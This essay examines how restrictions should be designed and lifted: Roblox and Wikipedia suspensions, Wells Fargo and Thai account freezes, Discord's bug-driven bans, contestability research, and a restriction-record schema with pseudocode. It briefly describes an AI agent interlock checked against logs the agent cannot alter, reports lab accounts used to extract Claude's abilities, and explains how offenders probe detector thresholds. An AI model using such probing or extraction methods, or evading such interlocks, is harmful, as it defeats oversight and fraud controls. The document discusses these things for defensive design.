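For social platforms, L depends partly on how often returning users break the rules again. *In Suspense About Suspensions* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports the best evidence, which comes from two experiments on the gaming platform Roblox. Roblox randomly gave 511,304 users either a one-hour or a one-day suspension for their first violation in a month. Before the 26-day experiment ended, 27 per cent of those suspended for an hour had broken a rule again, compared with about 25 per cent of those suspended for a day. Among 262,745 users on their second violation in a month, 47 per cent reoffended after a one-day suspension and about 43 per cent after a three-day suspension. The difference shrank over time but had not disappeared after three weeks.

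Longer suspensions therefore work, but they add a lot of suspension time. Giving 1,000 first-time violators a day instead of an hour adds 23,000 hours of suspension and keeps about 18 of them from reoffending during the experiment. That is roughly 53 added days for each person kept from reoffending, and the second experiment gives almost the same figure. Roblox left the most serious violations out of both experiments, so the ratio might be better for those.

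Many users also seem to have evaded their suspensions by switching accounts. After the one-hour suspensions ended and before the one-day suspensions did, the one-day group's reoffence rate was only 33 per cent lower than the one-hour group's. It would have been 100 per cent lower if nobody had switched. Where a new account is easy to open, lifting a suspension early does less harm than it seems, because the offender may already be using another account.

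On Wikipedia, blocks of more than a day appeared no better than shorter ones at preventing reoffending. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for behaviour such as harassment or personal attacks. Moderators blocked 38.5 per cent of them again within six months. Of the editors blocked for more than a day, 30 per cent quit within a month, compared with 24 per cent after shorter blocks. Moderators may give worse offenders longer blocks, though, which would hide any deterrent effect. An effect as small as the one on Roblox would also be hard to detect among so few editors.

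Editors reoffended less when a moderator shortened their blocks on appeal, although the typical cut was only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people behave better when they feel fairly treated. Moderators may instead be good at spotting who will behave, since they more often shorten the blocks of editors who apologise. Either explanation would be a reason to let a person read appeals.

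Company figures are harder to interpret. Xbox (2023) said that a third of the players it temporarily suspended in 2022 received a second suspension. After it brought in a strike system with shorter suspensions for minor offences, Xbox (2024) said that 88 per cent of players with a strike received no further penalty. But that figure covers only the system's first months, so those players had less time to reoffend.

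*I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that 1,626 of 56,927 accounts that Twitter had suspended around India's 2019 election were active again about three months later. Those that tweeted both before and after their suspension posted 54 per cent less on average afterwards, with similar content. The study did not count violations, so these users may have become more careful or just lost interest. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that, over three months, more than 2.1 million Facebook users had a first strike removed by completing a short exercise, but not how many of them then broke another rule.

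### What wrongful freezes cost, and who pays

Between 2011 and 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag deposits that might be fraudulent. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts there. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, customers had no access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

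Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to pay over $160 million to more than one million customers, or about $160 each. That average is only a rough guide to H because it reflects an agreed payment rather than measured losses, and a customer who missed a rent payment may have lost far more. The order also came six years after the practice ended.

Other payments vary widely. HMRC's compensation for wrongly suspended Child Benefit averaged about £63 per recipient. Another large American bank used a fraud filter that froze people's unemployment benefits. According to JD Supra, it had to return the money, compensate customers for the resulting losses, and pay $225 million in penalties.

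Whether an organisation pays for its mistakes in restricting people affects how often it makes them. If freezing an innocent customer's account does as much harm as letting a fraud through, a bank should freeze an account only when fraud is more likely than not. But if the bank must refund fraud victims in full and pays innocent customers only a tenth of what a freeze costs them, it minimises its own costs by freezing accounts whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent.

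Fraud victims don't always have a claim against the bank either. A man in New Zealand argued that a bank should have frozen a mule account sooner, because it had received a warning eight days before he reported the scam. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Nothing about transactions or use of mule account gave bank grounds* (2026) concluded that the bank had no grounds for suspicion.

### Thailand's frozen accounts

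In September 2025, Thai police and banks began tracing scam money beyond mules' accounts to the accounts that mules had paid, according to *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (The Nation, Thailand, 2025). If a mule paid for lunch by QR code, the tracing now extended to the food stall's account.

Many small retailers found their accounts frozen with little or no warning. By the weekend of 13 September, people were queuing at cash machines, and some shops had put up signs refusing bank transfers. Chiang Mai Citylife's *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (2025) reports that vendors at a market in Chiang Mai kept accepting transfers because they could not sell without them. Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) describes one merchant who waited almost two months for her account to be unfrozen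 and spent tens of thousands of baht (30,000 baht is about $900) on printing documents and meeting officials.

The cost includes lost sales at shops that refused transfers, even though those shops had not been frozen. If freezes cost 1,000 innocent merchants 5,000 baht each, and fear of a freeze costs another 100,000 shops 100 baht each, the second group bears two-thirds of the loss.

Nobody seems to know how many innocent people the freezes affected. The central bank said banks were suspending about 10,000 accounts a week, but *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts* (Tomas, 2025) gives a total of more than three million, which would take nearly six years at that rate.

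On 15 September the central bank and the banks announced new rules, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Banks would hold only the sum linked to a fraud and notify the customer by text or in the banking app. Customers who got in touch and had no link to fraud would get their money back within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. A senior digital ministry official insisted that the measure already covered only the suspect sum, although merchants and lawyers had described frozen accounts.

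He also said that more than 1,300 people had asked for a release, but only 300 had given the required name, ID number, account number and bank. Officials unlocked about 10 per cent of those 300 accounts and said that the rest looked like mule accounts. The central bank reported that banks had unblocked only 11 of about 100 accounts reviewed on one day, because most had a direct link to the money trail. A food stall that sold a meal to a mule would have such a link too, so this is poor evidence that the other 89 were guilty. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) quotes the same central bank official giving the limits of the verification process as another reason why there were only 11 releases, in what appear to be the same cases.

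In January 2026 the central bank attributed unusually large cash withdrawals in September to worries about the freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). The crackdown continued, and between October 2025 and June 2026 the authorities closed more than 351,000 mule accounts, or about 9,000 a week, and froze over 3.6 billion baht, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). They also reported helping 862 victims. These figures don't show whether the narrower holds let more stolen money escape, or how many of the closures were mistakes. Answering those questions would require comparable monthly figures for scam losses and complaints from before and after the change, and none appear to be public.

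### Narrower holds on weaker evidence

Thailand kept tracing money along the same trail but reduced how much a customer on it could lose. The decision formula supports that choice. Suppose L is 9. If a full freeze does 9 units of harm to an innocent customer, the bank must be more than 50 per cent sure that the account belongs to a mule, since 9/(9 + 9) is 50 per cent. If holding only the disputed sum does 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A bank that is 30 per cent sure should therefore not freeze the account, but it can hold the sum. Lawmakers who want to protect merchants can either demand stronger evidence or limit what banks may do on weak evidence.

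The narrow hold usually prevents less harm than the freeze because a mule can keep receiving stolen money in the rest of the account, but this calculation treats the two as equally effective. Suppose the hold prevents 80 per cent as much harm, or 7.2 units. Its threshold rises to 1/(1 + 7.2), or 12 per cent. A full freeze would then prevent only another 1.8 units of harm if the customer is a mule, and would cause another 8 units if the customer is innocent. The freeze is worth imposing only if the probability that the customer is a mule is above 8/(8 + 1.8), or 82 per cent.

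| Probability that the account belongs to a mule | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | Release everything |
| 12% to 82% | Hold the disputed sum |
| Above 82% | Freeze the whole account |

When a narrow hold is available, the standard for a full freeze thus rises from 50 to 82 per cent. The Wells Fargo order similarly requires the bank, when it suspects a deposit, to hold only that item or use another restraint short of a full freeze, if doing so is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

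The main danger is that many narrow holds may together do as much harm as a freeze, or more. If a bank freezes 100 accounts and 60 belong to mules, the 40 innocent customers suffer 40 × 9 = 360 units of harm. If it holds single sums in 1,000 accounts on weaker evidence, and 200 belong to mules, the 800 innocent customers suffer 800 × 1 = 800 units. The second policy may still be better overall, because it stops money in 200 mule accounts instead of 60, but it does more total harm to innocent customers.

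Holds can also accumulate on one person. A street vendor may barely notice a hold on one 100-baht payment, but 20 in a week could leave the vendor with no money to buy stock. H for each new hold should therefore account for the holds already in place. Even a single hold can be too large. The Phuket News reports that Thai police sometimes ordered banks to freeze more than an account contained, so customers saw a negative balance. A rule could limit the total, for example by requiring the evidence needed for a full freeze once holds cover a fifth of a customer's money.

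### The missing figures

The most important unknown is how much harm wrongly released accounts do. Thai officials said how many accounts they had unlocked, but not whether any of those accounts later received stolen money. The studies of suspended users count repeat violations but don't measure the damage. They also mostly follow people who had served a penalty, and people cleared by a reviewer may behave quite differently.

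Without an estimate of how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold, any threshold is a rough guess. If a wrongful hold does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release does between 3 and 30, the threshold could be anywhere from 25 per cent down to 3 per cent.

Wrongful freezes are easier to notice than wrongful releases because the frozen customer complains. Someone who loses money through a released account usually doesn't know that the bank had frozen it, and reports what looks like a new fraud. The bank has records of both the freeze and the fraud report, so it could check every account it releases for fraud reports over the next 90 days, add up the losses, and compare them with losses through similar accounts that it never restricted.

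## How to build the rule into an AI system

A bank can check what happens to released accounts only if it recorded when it froze each one, on what evidence, and why it lifted the freeze. The same record can specify who bears the burden of proof. If it also includes an end date and a default outcome if nobody acts, software can apply the rule even to cases everyone has forgotten.

### The restriction record

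Discord, a chat service, compares uploaded images with known harmful material. When it finds a match, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads while staff check the image. A record of such a pause might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | The image may break the rule against child abuse material |
| Evidence and source | Similarity of 0.91 to entry 4417 in version 12 of the image list |
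| Scope | Uploads only |
| Start | 4 July, 10 a.m. |
| Expiry | 6 July, 10 a.m. |
| Who may renew it | A staff reviewer who has seen the image |
| Who may lift it | Any staff reviewer |
| Burden of persuasion | The platform |
| Standard to renew | The image more likely than not breaks the rule |
| Standard to lift | The platform has not met the standard to renew |
| Default outcome | Uploads resume, but the image stays hidden |

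The life of a restriction then needs only a few rules.

```
impose(record):
    apply record.scope
    tell the restricted party the reason, scope, expiry and how to challenge

challenge(record, new_evidence):
    add new_evidence to record
    send record to a reviewer with a deadline

review(record):
    if the imposer has the burden of persuasion:
        keep = evidence meets standard_to_renew
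    else:
        keep = evidence does not meet standard_to_lift

    if not keep:                        lift
    else if a smaller scope is enough:  narrow, with a new expiry
    else:                               renew, with a new expiry

if an expiry or deadline passes without a review:
    apply record.default_outcome

every night:
    compare the restrictions in force with the records
    report any that are wider or older than the record allows
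```

The same software can run all five views. The reason, source, scope and start stay the same, and the other fields change as follows.

| View | Expiry | Standard at review | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restricted party proves the restriction wrong | None | To lift: probably unwarranted | It stays |
| The imposer justifies it | The date by which the imposer must make its case | To renew: probably warranted | It ends |
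| It ends unless renewed | A fixed date | To renew: stated grounds, preferably new ones | It ends |
| The burden shifts | A short deadline that starts when the party objects | To open a review: a modest reason for doubt. To renew: probably warranted | It stays if nobody objects, and ends if the imposer doesn't answer |
| A safety lock holds | None | To lift: near certainty that restart is safe | It stays |

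### How Discord lifted about 8,200 bans

The nightly comparison is meant to catch failures like the one Discord admitted in July 2026. A bug had turned its upload pauses into bans. Staff reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a user who reported being permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot. Discord's support team counted about 8,200 accounts since May, plus 200 from the latest weekend, while its chief technology officer put the first figure at about 8,000.

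Once Discord had found the bug, it unbanned every user it knew was affected, without requiring them to win individual appeals. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note under Discord's post disputed that everyone had been unbanned.

Discord restored the accounts quickly, but only after someone noticed the problem. If the bans were spread evenly over nine weeks, Discord was wrongly banning about 130 accounts a day, and the average user had been locked out for a month. The 200 bans that drew attention came at roughly the usual rate. They probably stood out because the banned users had all posted grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories, and could see what their cases had in common. Users banned earlier had posted other harmless images and had no such clue to the cause.

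Human review failed here because a reviewer's decision to clear an account had no effect on it. A 48-hour expiry might have ended the bans, unless the bug had disabled the expiry too. The nightly comparison is a better safeguard if it runs on separate software. On the first night, it would have found banned accounts whose records allowed only a pause in uploads.

### Keeping the evidence current

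An expiry date makes someone review a case again, but reviewing the same evidence achieves little. Whoever imposed the restriction can get newer evidence by rescoring the case, tracking its sources, or partly lifting the restriction.

Rescoring means running the detector again on data from after the restriction began. It works only if the restricted party can still act. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes an AI agent that detects payment fraud. Fraud that gets through shows up later, for example when the cardholder disputes the charge, but nobody learns that a wrongly blocked payment was genuine, because it never takes place. The agent scores payments from 1 to 5 and normally blocks the 4s and 5s. Each week it studies known outcomes and proposes changes to the borderline cases, blocking some 3s and releasing some 4s. The released payments provide the missing outcomes.

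Tracking sources helps when the evidence was wrong. Suppose one bad entry in an image list leads to 400 suspensions. If 30 per cent of users appeal and reviewers grant half the appeals, only 60 people get their accounts back. But if every record names the entry and the list version, one search finds all 400. The software should then remove the bad entry from each case and check what evidence is left. Suspensions with no other evidence end at once, and the rest go to a reviewer. The same search works for a faulty detector if the record names the software version.

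Partial release lets the imposer observe conduct, and suspicion fades if nothing goes wrong, as the decay formula describes. A bank that releases only the accounts that look safest never learns whether it is wrong about the others. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) identifies a similar problem in insurance, where an insurer that always investigates the claims it thinks most likely to be fraudulent may never form an accurate picture of fraud, however many claims it checks. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, giving those more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection.

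A bank could apply this idea by choosing 100 of its 2,000 restricted accounts at random and releasing them for a week, with a spending limit of £200 each. If 30 turn out to belong to money mules, the bank can lose at most £6,000, and it estimates that about 70 per cent of its restrictions are wrong, give or take nine percentage points. The estimate will be too high if some mules do nothing suspicious that week.

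### What lets people overturn a decision

The restricted party can also supply new evidence, but needs to know what would count. Explainable-AI software might tell a user that the account would have stayed open if it had been a year older. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that such explanations cannot overturn a decision. For example, an explanation might show that a longer history of genuine purchases would have *raised* a customer's fraud score. That makes no sense, so the model must be wrong about some similar customers, but it may still be right about this one.

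They identify three kinds of evidence that can be enough. The data about the person may be wrong. The person may have relevant evidence that the system never considered, as when a student accused of cheating produces early drafts. Or equally good models may disagree. Suppose a platform trains 100 models that differ only in details such as the random starting point, and 60 would suspend a user while 40 would not. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong, depending on whether the data justify a suspension, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this user.

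That is a good reason to look again, but it does not show which answer is right. The larger weakness is that Freiesleben and colleagues assume both sides want the correct decision, and leave adversaries to later work. A money mule, for example, could submit a forged invoice as the evidence the system had missed.

Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assumes the opposite, that the two sides are adversaries. It separates the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and asks only that people be able to meet the first, lower standard. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage, possibly because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. An explanation would expose such a mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. The bank could more simply show Aisha its records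 and ask whether they are correct.

For errors that are harder to find, Huang and Grote would let people choose a limited number of changed inputs to test, with help from a case worker. Case workers are expensive, and the paper leaves open how much cost is acceptable.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a right to run such tests. A person would have 30 days to ask for access, and could then try up to 50 changed inputs on the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer must then justify the difference. If the employer has not kept that version of the model, the presumption favours Maria.

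Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The one success without access came in 2021, when public outcry and pressure from legislators led California to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. Stewart acknowledges that the comparison is weak evidence of what access achieves, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and strong cases may get access more easily. All six cases against platforms failed despite full access because American law shields platforms from such claims, so a right to test a ban would help users little unless someone could order the platform to lift it.

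#### When testing helps offenders

Offenders can also use tests to learn how to get past a detector. Suppose a platform suspends accounts that send more than a secret number of messages an hour, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. Someone who can test any number will find the limit in about ten tries by halving the range each time. A spammer needs only that limit, so this risk remains even if Stewart's argument is right that 50 queries reveal less than 1 per cent of a typical model's decisions.

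Offenders can also use many accounts. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that rival laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. At 50 queries each, that many accounts could make 1.2 million queries. Stewart does recommend watching for coordinated queries, and would let only licensed representatives test fraud detectors, and only after a delay.

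In Gaikwad's experiments, an attacker who learned the nearest input that would have changed the result could reconstruct a filter with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that uses only the result. Sending only borderline cases to human review can similarly help an attacker, because each review reveals that the threshold is close. But such review is the better defence against someone who already knows the threshold, so a bank has to decide which kind of attacker concerns it more. The gap between the two approaches is a worst case and disappears for some simple filters. Gaikwad also assumes that the bank cannot change its response rule during an attack, though a real bank could.

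A platform might instead choose a detector that is harder to fool. In a bot-detection test in *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), using an exact check for gaming to choose the model reduced susceptibility from 60 per cent to about 10. The chosen model was slightly worse at telling bots from people, scoring 0.727 instead of 0.763 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A rougher check gave a susceptibility of zero for a model whose true figure was 57 per cent, so a platform that relied on it might open its detector to testing far too soon.

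Together, these papers support telling everyone what they are accused of, showing them the data behind it, and letting them add evidence. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about government AI, also recommends that people be able to raise relevant factors that the software leaves out. These steps reveal little about a detector's threshold. Direct testing suits decisions like Maria's, where the person gains little by deceiving the model. For fraud and spam, an independent tester could run the queries and report only whether a change that should not matter altered the result.

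### Four designs

The deadlines below are illustrations, and an imposer should adjust them once it knows how quickly its own evidence ages.

| Restriction | What stops at once | What must happen next | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension over a post | Posting. The user can still read messages and download files | The platform names the post and the rule immediately, and answers a challenge within 7 days. A person may renew the suspension on day 14 | Posting resumes on day 14, but the disputed post stays hidden |
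| Fraud hold | Use of the disputed sum | The bank identifies the payment within a day and decides within 5 days of the customer's reply | The bank releases the money on day 30 and covers the loss if it was stolen |
| Watchlist entry that bans flying | Boarding a plane | The agency gives a specific allegation within 14 days, or lets a security-cleared lawyer see the file. An official outside the agency decides on renewal every 90 days | The ban becomes an extra search |
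| AI agent interlock | The unsafe action, and any other action that changes something outside the agent's workspace | An operator responds within 15 minutes, and a second one within 4 hours if the first does not | The agent stays stopped, and after 24 hours a person takes over its task |

A suspended user should be able to post again by default, because the platform can reimpose the suspension within minutes, while the user can do nothing if a reviewer never opens the file. A permanent ban would require a person to read the user's reply and be persuaded that the violation happened. An account locked for suspected hijacking should instead stay locked until the owner proves ownership, because unlocking it could give the intruder control. In the meantime, the platform should keep the account's files and offer people who have lost their phones another way to prove ownership.

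Releasing stolen money is much harder to undo than delaying a legitimate payment, which would normally favour keeping the hold, but an open-ended hold gives the bank no reason to decide. If the hold has a deadline and the bank covers any loss from missing it, a £50 investigation of a £10,000 payment is worth its cost whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.5 per cent and the investigation would reveal it, so the bank will rarely let the deadline pass in a suspicious case. The police or a court could extend the hold with an order that specifies the sum and sets an end date.

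If the agency misses the deadline to renew a watchlist flight ban, an extra search before boarding should replace the ban, so that a dangerous passenger doesn't board unchecked and a harmless one isn't grounded for years. The search requirement should end after two years unless the agency renews it, because old reports lose value and the burden of repeated searches grows. Even if all 6,000 or so Americans on the watchlist were banned from flying, reviewing each case for two hours four times a year would take only about 29 full-time staff.

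The agent stays stopped because a wrong restart could delete data or send money that nobody can recover, and waiting does not make a restart safer. The operator has to check the restart conditions using logs that the agent cannot alter. Before the lock fully takes effect, the system should complete or undo any half-finished step. The 24-hour limit applies to the task, not the lock, so the people who depend on the work get it done without anyone releasing the agent early.

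### Restrictions that outlive their reasons

Even a well-designed expiry can fail if software renews restrictions automatically. The renewal function should reject any request unless it names a person and includes evidence newer than the last renewal. For a total lock, that evidence has to come from an investigation. After two renewals, the case should go to someone outside the team that imposed the restriction. The reviewer audits described earlier can show whether the people who sign renewals read the files.

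A flag can remain in another database after the original restriction ends. Suppose a bank shares a fraud flag with five other firms, later clears the customer, and asks all five to delete it. If each request succeeds 95 per cent of the time, there is a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) that at least one copy remains. The customer may then be refused a loan years later without knowing why. Sharing a link to the bank's current record is safer. Where firms need their own copies, each copy should expire after 30 days unless the bank confirms it, so that the flag is removed if a message is lost.

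The hardest failure to spot is treating a flag based on an earlier one as new evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of a group of bank customers are money mules, and a flag is six times as likely for a mule as for an innocent customer. One flag raises the probability that a customer is a mule from 10 to 40 per cent, and a second, independent flag would raise it to 80. But if the second system flagged the customer only because the first one had, the probability is still 40 per cent. A reviewer who sees two flags may not realise this unless both records show the same original source.

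AI agents can make this mistake on a large scale. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, concerns 308 couriers whom a risk engine had warned but never deactivated. The agent must deactivate those who steal orders. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, learned to identify thieves mainly from the engine's own past deactivations, along with theft cases that staff had confirmed. Its predictions matched those labels very well, scoring 0.932 on the same scale as the bot detectors, but that score treated couriers whom the engine had wrongly deactivated as thieves. The prompt had recommended these labels, and the agent's note warned that they were not independent proof of intent, so the example shows a risk in the instructions as much as in the model.

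Developers can reduce this risk by marking lifted restrictions as withdrawn and keeping them out of training data and later decisions. Auditors still need to see them, so deleting them would be a mistake.

The organisers of the workshop on government AI also recommended testing with realistic scenarios before launch. For a restriction system, developers could create dummy accounts, clear some of them, let deadlines pass on others, and correct a source that several accounts share. They should then try to use each account, because Discord's staff cleared thousands of people who still could not log in.
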